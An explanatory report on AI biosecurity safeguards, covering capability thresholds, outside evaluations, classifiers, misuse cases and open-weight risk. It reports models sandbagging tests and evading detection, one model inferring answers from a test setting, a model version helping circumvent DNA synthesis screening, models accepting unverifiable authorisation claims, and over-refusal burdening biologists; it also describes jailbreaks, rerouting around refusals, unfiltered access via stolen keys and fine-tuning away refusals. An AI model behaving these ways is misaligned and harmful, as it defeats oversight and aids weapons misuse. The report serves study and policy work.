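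This is a sensible way to handle doubt when protections impose little burden. ASL-3 required some extra computing and occasionally blocked a question wrongly, whereas leaving it off could have led to deaths if Opus 4 was dangerous. But the same rule makes the threshold less informative over time. By June 2026 Anthropic would apply the CB-1 classification to a model as strong as Mythos 5 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. CB-1 therefore no longer distinguishes one leading model from another, and the important judgements are now about CB-2.

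### Mythos 5 and the line for novel weapons

Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5, the public version, but lacks some of its safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this was "much less clear" than for earlier models.

The strongest evidence that the model had reached CB-2 came from an exercise about protecting crops. Anthropic paired six biologists with six people skilled at using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and two of those were among the world's leading experts on the organism concerned. The other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working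 days to produce without AI.

If a generalist with Mythos 5 can match a world-leading specialist, the model has replaced the specialist, which is what CB-2 is about. However, there were only three pairs on each side, so one unusually good or bad pair could have changed the result. All six pairs also had the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it, although people would expect them to.

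Anthropic also gave weight to a test in which models predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. Some runs included training data that could mislead a model. Earlier models did worse with this data but Mythos 5 did not, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement. Several red teamers also reported getting work from the model that they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

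The evidence on the other side mostly concerned originality and judgement. Mythos 5 recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It tended to accept whatever plan the user proposed, and sometimes carried out a plan after identifying a flaw in it. It also underestimated how errors build up over a long project. In one trial, five teams each planned a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had at least one critical gap, although each team included a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models.

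Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not replace most kinds of world-class expertise, though it may in a few areas. But Anthropic thought that, without safeguards, the model could probably speed up an expert team's work on a novel biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success. It rated the overall risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

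These statements are consistent because CB-2 is defined by whether a model can replace experts, and a model can help experts a great deal without replacing them. But a yes-or-no threshold poorly describes a danger that grows gradually. A state programme that already employs specialists would benefit from faster work even if the model couldn't replace them.

Anthropic also seems to have applied a different burden of proof than it did the year before. It gave Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not show that the model was clearly below the threshold. It described Mythos 5 as "near the border" of the next threshold but still counted it as below. The classification mattered less in practice than this suggests, because Anthropic restricted the public version's biology capabilities anyway. However, it did not raise its security to a new level, even though it thought a determined, well-resourced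 state would have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected model, for example by stealing the weights. This gap is important because CB-2 is largely about well-resourced teams.

Anthropic reached the same verdict on the next version, Mythos 5.1, and an outside group reviewed the public evidence for it. The reviewers agreed that the model probably did not reach CB-2 but thought the evaluation would be too shallow for more powerful models. They had four main criticisms:

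- The verdict depended heavily on the opinions of a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.
- Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026, and exercises with human experts may become too slow as models improve faster.
- In a test of designing genetic sequences, people had two to three hours, while the model had an allowance of text that would cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that this gave the people two to ten times the resources, so the score may understate what the model can do.
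- Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version to test for other risks but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk.

Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 lend some support to the third criticism. The model did better on almost every measure of the same task when the company gave it up to 24 hours, twice the text allowance and reports on eight earlier attempts. Someone who had stolen the weights could spend at least as long on the task.

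The reviewers' agreement only weakly confirms the verdict. They worked from what Anthropic had published, so they could point out how much the verdict relied on expert opinion but could not check whether the experts were right.

### How outside testing changed a release

Testers can report first findings within days when a developer gives them access to a model before release. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, and SecureBio reported its first findings four days later.

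The important finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in a test that asks an AI agent to get around DNA synthesis screening, the checks that companies make on DNA orders and the people who place them. OpenAI protects the model with classifiers and by training it to refuse. It gave SecureBio a version with the classifiers turned off, so the test measured how well the training worked alone. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request under the same conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping, but a user could have applied the same help to the original sequence.

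On 6 November, OpenAI sent a corrected version that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after testing began.

Despite the jump from 2.1% to 100%, the correction made little difference to ordinary users, because in the versions with all the normal safeguards, classifiers had already blocked every request. But SecureBio points out that attackers may get past the classifiers, and that developers may turn them off for users with trusted access. In those cases, the correction restored a layer of protection that OpenAI had lost, apparently without noticing.

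It is also unclear how far the correction extends beyond the test the model had failed. OpenAI knew which test that was, and a perfect score on a known test is weaker evidence than a good score on a new one. Still, outsiders found a specific fault in the model in time for OpenAI to fix it.

### Weaknesses of the tests

Many of the tests are now too easy. By April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was outscoring every human expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests. OpenAI thinks that two of the three tests on which GPT-6 Astra exceeded the High warning level may be saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between new models, and is considering retiring both. Saturated tests do little harm at High, where the safeguards are already on, but they matter more at CB-2 and Critical, where developers need early warning of new dangers.

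Three of OpenAI's four tests for Critical are new, and the company says it was difficult to set warning levels for them. It relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. One of the tests it retired asked the model to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target. The model was not supposed to know that exactly one always did, but some versions inferred this from the name of a setting in the test software. With that information, a model could score about 20% by guessing, and the warning level was only 30%.

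Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to ability. On a long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, although two of the company's earlier models had scored above that. Anthropic attributes the drop to Mythos 5 writing shorter answers and leaving out small steps that the marking scheme rewards, rather than to a real loss of ability. This is probably right, so a score just under the threshold is not much reassurance.

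A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform in tests without being caught, it avoided detection. Anthropic noticed that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing or underperforming on a small share of biology tasks, though Anthropic does not think this affected its conclusions. There is no evidence that either model hid a dangerous ability in biology. But the procedure works only if removing the safeguards reveals everything a model can do, which is becoming harder to check.

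### Secrecy and self-assessment

Outsiders often can't tell how serious these problems are because developers publish only part of their methods. Developers withhold the rest mainly because publishing the tests could spread dangerous information. A full set of questions about making a biological weapon, with correct answers and a marking scheme, would help someone trying to make one. Secrecy also keeps the tests valid, since a model may learn published questions during training.

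These are good reasons to withhold the questions and answers, but weaker reasons to withhold how many experts took part, how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's full abilities, or why it chose a particular warning level. Developers could also show the sensitive material to independent experts, who would publish their conclusions and how confident they were. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 asked for this as a minimum.

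The developer chooses the tests, the warning levels and usually the outside testers, and then decides what the results mean for its own product. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that company's latest framework, considers the framework an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". The same is largely true of Anthropic and OpenAI. Outside testers add an independent view. To protect its independence, the tester SecureBio discloses the money it takes from some developers to cover its costs, and never accepts terms that depend on the results. However, it can test only the models that developers give it, and only for as long as they allow, which was eight days for GPT-5.5.

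Even a fully independent judge would have no way to check its verdicts. A doctor can check a screening test by seeing which patients later fall ill. Nobody can do the same for CB-1 or CB-2, because there is no known set of models that did or did not enable an attack. The rates of false alarms and missed dangers are therefore unknown. Developers have mostly responded by adding protections when they are unsure, and much of the burden falls on legitimate biologists when a model refuses to help with their work.

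## What does restricting a hosted model prevent?

The third premise is that restricting access keeps dangerous help from at least some of the people who would misuse it. The developer of a hosted model can restrict access at several points, from when someone opens an account until weeks after the model answers. The restrictions at each point stop different people, and a skilled scientist with a plausible reason for asking may get past most of them.

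### The path of a request

The first restriction is on who can open an account. Developers can turn away customers from some countries, ask for proof of identity, and look for signs that a new account belongs to someone they have already banned. These checks deter people who would not go to much trouble, but they do less against anyone who buys access through a reseller, because the developer sees only the reseller's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one reseller account through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

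Classifiers then check the request. Fable 5 has two sets for biology and chemistry. The older, narrower set, which Anthropic uses on all its recent leading models, blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The newer, broader set also catches dual-use research, which has both peaceful and harmful applications.

Classifiers work best against novices, who have to ask for most of what they need and may not know how to disguise the purpose. An expert can ask for just the missing piece, and the request may look like any other research question. People also find ways to get harmful content past classifiers. Some of these methods, called universal jailbreaks, defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. Anthropic thinks preventing all of them is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones take so much time and effort that it can detect them before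 anyone uses them at scale.

In Anthropic's own apps, an Opus model answers any request that the broader set of filters has flagged. Business customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal and a reason by default, and can arrange their own fallback. Rerouting makes a false alarm less disruptive because the user still gets an answer. But a malicious user also gets an answer, limited only by the weaker model's ability and its narrower filters.

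If the classifiers let a request through, the model may still refuse it. Trained refusal works better on blunt requests than on those backed by a believable story. It can also weaken from one version to the next, as it did in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not check somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

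Each of these layers checks only one request or conversation at a time. Logs let staff review weeks of conversations across many accounts and notice someone who has split a suspicious project into harmless-looking questions, but by then the model has usually answered them. Some business customers also have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer keeps no record of what they ask. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models mostly solves this problem, apart from exceptions such as the one it made for Fable 5.1.

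When a developer's staff find misuse, they can ban the account and report what they know to the authorities. A determined user can get around the ban by opening another account. The report may achieve more, because a government, unlike a developer, can investigate a person or a laboratory.

### One model in two forms

Anthropic's filters used to be much narrower. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses.

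By June 2026 Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough. It worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. It therefore put the broad filter on Fable 5 and reserved the less restricted version, Mythos 5, for vetted users, starting with organisations that defend important software. It planned to lift the filters one field at a time, so that approved biologists would get a version without the biology filters but with the cybersecurity filters still on.

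It is hard to tell from the published figures how well the biology filters work. Anthropic's estimate that fewer than 5% of sessions trigger a classifier is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about virology. It doesn't show how often a biologist gets rerouted, or how many dangerous requests get through. The detailed attack tests that Anthropic published at launch covered the cybersecurity filters, so they are only indirect evidence about the biology filters. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity filters, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

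The most informative numbers for chemical and biological filters are older. In January 2025 Anthropic published a test of an early version of its classifiers, using 10,000 artificial attack prompts. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, while the model refused only 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic. These attacks were automated, and a patient person may do better. When Time published its report, participants in Anthropic's bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak, which the company patched after paying the finder $25,000.

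The small rise in refusals in that test suggests that a narrow filter need not inconvenience many people. The false alarms of summer 2026 came mostly from Anthropic's decision to make its filter cover nearly all of biology. The company says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) that it did this knowing it would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while Anthropic built a more precise filter. Programmers and office workers therefore got Fable 5 sooner, while biologists dealt with most of the false alarms.

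The August update narrowed the filter. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. If those tests reflect normal use, about that share of the biology requests previously passed on were ones that Anthropic now considers safe for Fable 5 to answer. They include questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and some clinical questions from doctors and nurses.

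Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how much it misses. Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards on Fable 5.1 in September.

### Vetting the user instead of the question

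OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-Rosalind by putting the whole model behind trusted access, so members of the public cannot send it even a harmless question. An outsider has no public version to probe for weaknesses, and to gain access has to deceive OpenAI or an approved organisation, or steal an approved user's login. But someone OpenAI turns away can still use its general models, which also have considerable biological ability, though filters restrict its use.

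OpenAI also runs a special access programme that gives selected life science institutions a less restricted version of its services. OpenAI reviews each applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, though the models still block some content. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

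Vetting gives a developer more information about users, but their employer is easier to verify than their intentions. Vetting would miss an employee of a respectable laboratory who intends harm. It also excludes well-intentioned people who lack the right employer, since OpenAI's programme is only for institutions that already have a service agreement with the company.

Anthropic was slower to provide this kind of access for biologists. In June it expected the first researchers to join within weeks. In August it still limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models, but it had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists it was developing with the US government. By September a Life Sciences Verification Program was offering Mythos 5.1 to approved people and organisations.

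### A filter for nuclear weapons

A filter for nuclear weapons content is harder for a company to build because much of the knowledge it would need to recognise is classified. In 2025 Anthropic worked on one with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. The agency's experts listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's engineers use it. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and tested it on artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones.

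Anthropic then used the classifier on some of its real traffic, where it did raise false alarms. When events in the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic identified these as false alarms using a second system that analyzes flagged conversations together.

Even a very accurate filter will flag mostly harmless conversations if real attempts are rare. Suppose that one in 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects is a genuine attempt to get help with a weapon, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In ten million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 attempts and flag about 100,000 harmless conversations, more than 1,000 for every real attempt it caught. The same arithmetic applies to biology. This is one reason to respond to a flag by examining the conversation more closely,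 or by having a weaker model answer, rather than treating the flag as proof of bad intent.

Anthropic does not appear to have published newer accuracy figures for the nuclear filter. The seven kinds of misuse in its September 2026 report do not include nuclear weapons, though the report contains only selected cases. The closest case is a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write rocket guidance software and was also working on a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km. Anthropic treats this as a conventional weapons case. Its safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the company has since added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

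A nuclear filter probably prevents less than a biological one, even if it works perfectly, because the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting fissile material. The filter is still a worthwhile precaution, since few people have a legitimate need for a chatbot's help with the details of a warhead.

### Five biological cases

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The users were all working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. None of them used Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries. As far as Anthropic knows, no other AI developer had published evidence of this kind.

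The classifiers made the most difference in a case involving chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for months. In May 2026 they blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that would help the virus spread and evade the immune system. This is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. It can help vaccine designers, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

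The classifiers had blocked every exchange about the application, but the military connection worried Anthropic's staff enough to investigate. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had noticed that customers disliked Claude's refusals, and had built a way to send sensitive requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic also reroutes risky questions, but to a weaker model.

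Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network behind them, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude later helped edit its written results, which described the changes to the virus more as losses of function than as gains. The filter worked as designed and alerted Anthropic to a much larger operation, but there is no sign that it slowed the research much.

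In the second case, a researcher outside the United States was studying how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. These viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread easily between humans. The researcher hid their location and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic discovered this in May 2026 but does not explain how. All the conversations took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's weakest class of models, because classifiers on its stronger models block such work. The company estimates that the help was mostly clerical, such as analysing data and planning studies.

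This is the report's best evidence that restriction reduces the help a skilled person gets. It depends on Anthropic's own judgement of how useful the conversations were, and a researcher who sends thousands of messages presumably finds them worth the time. But a stronger model would probably have helped more.

The classifiers allowed the other three projects. One was a grant application about orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, for a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. The applicant reached Claude through the reseller with more than a dozen customers. Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to a group of accounts it had already banned. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus by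 removing a gene. But knowing which genes disable the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to keep or strengthen that effect.

Opus 5 also answers the requests that Fable 5's biology filter reroutes. Users then get a somewhat less capable model, but it can still draft a virology research plan in an hour.

The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to build a catalogue of venom toxins and software for improving their properties. The stated goal was to develop new painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered paralysing toxins related to export-controlled substances. Another researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in the quarterly progress reports.

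Anthropic says its classifier let most of this through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic banned the researchers in May 2026 for using Claude from countries where it is not available, which clearly broke its rules whatever the purpose of their research.

### Why intent is so hard to read

A scientist might keep a toxin's name out of a report to hide a weapons programme, or because the funder is secretive or a rival might read it. Anthropic could not tell which, and even the scientist may not know. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. It employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the overall goal.

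A better classifier can't solve this problem, because the text doesn't show what the user intends. Anthropic concludes from these cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through trusted access, combined with filters and records. But trusted access would not have established intent here either, since these people had real expertise and belonged to credible institutions. A vetting programme could exclude them for their country or military ties, though that would be a judgement about whom to trust with research that might be peaceful.

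A ban on everyone at what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions would mostly affect harmless work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to these institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

The five cases provide little evidence about novices or about people Anthropic never noticed. Filters may have stopped novices so early that there was nothing to investigate, or very few novices may have tried. Fable and Mythos don't appear in these cases, but that is only weak evidence that their stronger safeguards work, because Fable 5 had been available to the public for less than three months by the end of the period the report covers.

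The cases do show that hosted models can have a benefit even when they block nothing. Scientists told Claude about grants, laboratories and progress reports that no outsider would normally see. A developer can pass such information to a government, which may then learn about a worrying programme early. This benefit would shrink if scientists with something to hide moved to models that keep no records.

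### When the filters are off

Safeguards can also fail because the developer has turned them off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one case, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations that should have caught the mistake.

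Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and many of those firms had no screening that would have stopped even a would-be attacker with basic training. Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations had possible dual uses.

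In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then withholding from the public. They had access to Mythos Preview without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and fixed the problem the same day.

There is no evidence that either failure helped anyone make a weapon. But published tests of a filter measure only how it performs when it is running, and this one was off for eleven months for a group the size of a small city. Anthropic concluded that similar problems it does not know about had become more likely.

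### What the filters cost biologists

A filter that blocks work on pathogens and toxins also blocks some of the work that protects people from them, because much legitimate research looks dangerous from the outside. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that sharply lower a victim's blood pressure.

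Anthropic's own results suggest what outside biologists are missing. Its protein design experts used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design by about ten times, and they found strong drug candidates for nine of the 14 proteins they targeted. These are the company's figures for its own staff, and most laboratories would probably gain less. Biologists without approval can still use an Opus model, so they lose the difference in capability between the two models. Anthropic also offered possible exemptions from its filters to researchers with grants for rare disease research.

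The filters and the 30-day record-keeping rule also make it harder for outsiders to check what the public version can do. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also held back their private questions because of the record-keeping rule.

The narrow filters are worth having despite these drawbacks. They inconvenience few people and make a model much less useful to novices, who have few other sources of expert help. The case for the broad filters is weaker. They mainly affect skilled users, whose requests look most like those of legitimate researchers and who are best able to find help elsewhere. But skilled users are also the people who might get closest to a new weapon with a strong model's help, and the bird flu case suggests that confining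 them to weaker models reduces the help they get.

The broad filters therefore make most sense as a temporary measure while a developer sets up proper vetting. Anthropic took about two months to enrol its first biologists, and people at small institutes and in countries that the vetting programmes do not cover will probably wait longest. If they never get access, the filters will restrict them permanently, while a well-funded weapons programme that the filters were meant to stop can look for another supplier.

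## What protection is left once a model's weights are published?

A weapons programme that cannot get help from a hosted model can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Nobody vets the user, filters the requests or keeps a log. The only remaining protections are in the weights. The model may refuse to help, or it may never have learned the dangerous material.

### Why refusals come off

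In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI published in August 2025. When they wrote, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the files, but that would not remove the copies people already have.

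The safeguards on those copies are also easy to lose. A separate filter works only if the person running the model chooses to use it. Trained refusal is part of the model, but the developer adds it after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model acquires most of its knowledge from an enormous amount of text. This later training is much shorter, and it changes how the model responds to a dangerous question but leaves most of the knowledge in place. Anyone who has the weights can continue the training and reward the model for complying. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that safeguards added after pretraining have generally failed after a small amount of such training. Retraining a model for a harmless purpose can even weaken its refusals by accident.

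Retraining the largest models takes skill and a lot of computing power, which a novice won't have. But one skilled team can remove the refusals and publish the modified model for others to download, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Casper and colleagues say that thousands of open-weight text models have already been modified specifically to disable their safeguards.

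### How often open models refuse in the first place

Many open-weight models would need little modification for misuse. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 models from ten major developers, released between 2022 and 2026. Fifteen experts with doctorate-level knowledge wrote the test's 542 prompts. A model should refuse 249 of these no matter who asks, because they request the most dangerous information. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which a model should discuss only with verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some are borderline.

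In SecureBio's tests, the most cautious model refused almost all of the 398 dangerous and dual-use prompts, and the least cautious refused fewer than 10%. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Cautious models could still help with ordinary biology, since even the strictest answered 75% of the harmless prompts and most models answered nearly all. Google's hosted model Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more after Google added a filter during the three months of testing. Google could make that change for every user at once, but a developer can't do this for a model people have downloaded.

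The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones. Publicly known jailbreaks did not help much and often made its answers less detailed.

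In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology or offensive hacking tasks, The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. That is a worse result than CAISI's, probably because the tasks differed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose but never refused when given only the technical work, so someone who wants help with a weapon has good reason to leave the purpose out.

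These tests measure how often models refuse, and CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct. The tests matter most for novices, who are likely to use a model unmodified. For anyone who can modify a model or find a modified copy, the risk depends on what the model can do once it no longer refuses.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

To estimate what protection would be left once gpt-oss's weights were published, OpenAI first trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Before this, developers had usually tested the version they were about to release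 and reported how often it refused.

OpenAI first retrained the model to remove its refusals. The retrained model refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained it further on biology and on using a web browser, and compared it with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of its hosted model o3 that did not refuse.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
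|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Knowledge that people usually pick up only in the laboratory | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in scientists' own unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

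SecureBio ran four more biology tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High threshold in either field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology evaluations. OpenAI therefore judged the added risk small and published the weights.

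Retraining the model was a much better test than counting refusals, which would have told a developer almost nothing about what the retrained version could do. On the written questions about biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline of 20%.

But the comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it seems. OpenAI had placed o3 below High, even though it had outperformed most virology experts in their own specialities. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a perhaps 35% chance that o3 at its best exceeded the companies' own danger thresholds. If it did, a model slightly weaker than o3 might exceed them too. OpenAI also did not restore the biology documents it had filtered out of the original training data,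 and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who restored them might make the model more capable.

### When every release is only a little worse

Comparing a model with other open models tests the marginal risk of releasing it. This reasoning is sound for a single developer, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one can already be downloaded. The test also means that small, harmless models don't need expensive evaluations.

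Comparing a new model with the best open one becomes a problem when every developer does it, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose developers accept any model that scores up to three points above the best open one on a biology test, about the smallest lead that gpt-oss had over DeepSeek R1 in SecureBio's tests. Ten such releases could raise the best open score by 30 points, although each developer could truthfully say that it had added little. The baseline has already moved. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 in 2025, and Reflection compared Beam with the newer Kimi K3 in 2026.

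Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could gradually take open models to High or Critical without any single release making a clear jump. They recommend considering absolute risk as well. In practice this means setting a fixed limit above which a developer does not publish the weights, even if a rival already has. Tse and colleagues would set that limit lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because developers can't rely on filters or account bans once the weights are public. They also want developers to periodically review the total risk the releases have added.

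Comparing a downloadable model's capabilities with a hosted model's can also understate the danger of releasing the weights. OpenAI used o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by evading the safeguards. But evading them takes effort and risks discovery, while a downloaded model of the same ability gives the help without that effort or risk.

A developer that keeps to a fixed limit loses users to rivals that publish anyway, and it may prevent very little misuse. That makes the marginal test attractive to each company even when all of them would be safer with a shared limit.

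### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can filter documents on dangerous subjects out of the training data before pretraining. Removing the model's refusals later cannot expose knowledge the model never learned.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to put harmless documents back. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

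The team then tested the models on published questions about biology relevant to weapons, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When the team did not show the models the possible answers side by side, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They scored as well as the unfiltered model on subjects unrelated to biology.

Next, the team tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by retraining them on about 300 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models whose safeguards had been added after pretraining. Retraining on unrelated text quickly undid one of those other safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

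Filtering also failed when dangerous information came with the question, for example from a web search, because the filtered model could still use it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find such information may not need the model. But a novice might find a technical paper and need help to understand it. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, helped. But every combination of defences failed when the team both retrained the model and supplied the information.

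The "more than ten times" figure is also less impressive in money terms, because Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable documents and knows how to train a model. Those requirements may stop a novice working alone, but they would hardly slow a state programme.

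Later work gives some reasons for optimism. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a harmless document often contains a few dangerous passages. This achieved the same effect with less loss of useful knowledge, and it worked better as models got larger, although the largest tested had only 1.8 billion weights. *DETER* (2026) explores whether developers, instead of just discarding the dangerous documents, could use them during pretraining to make the subject harder for the model to learn later.

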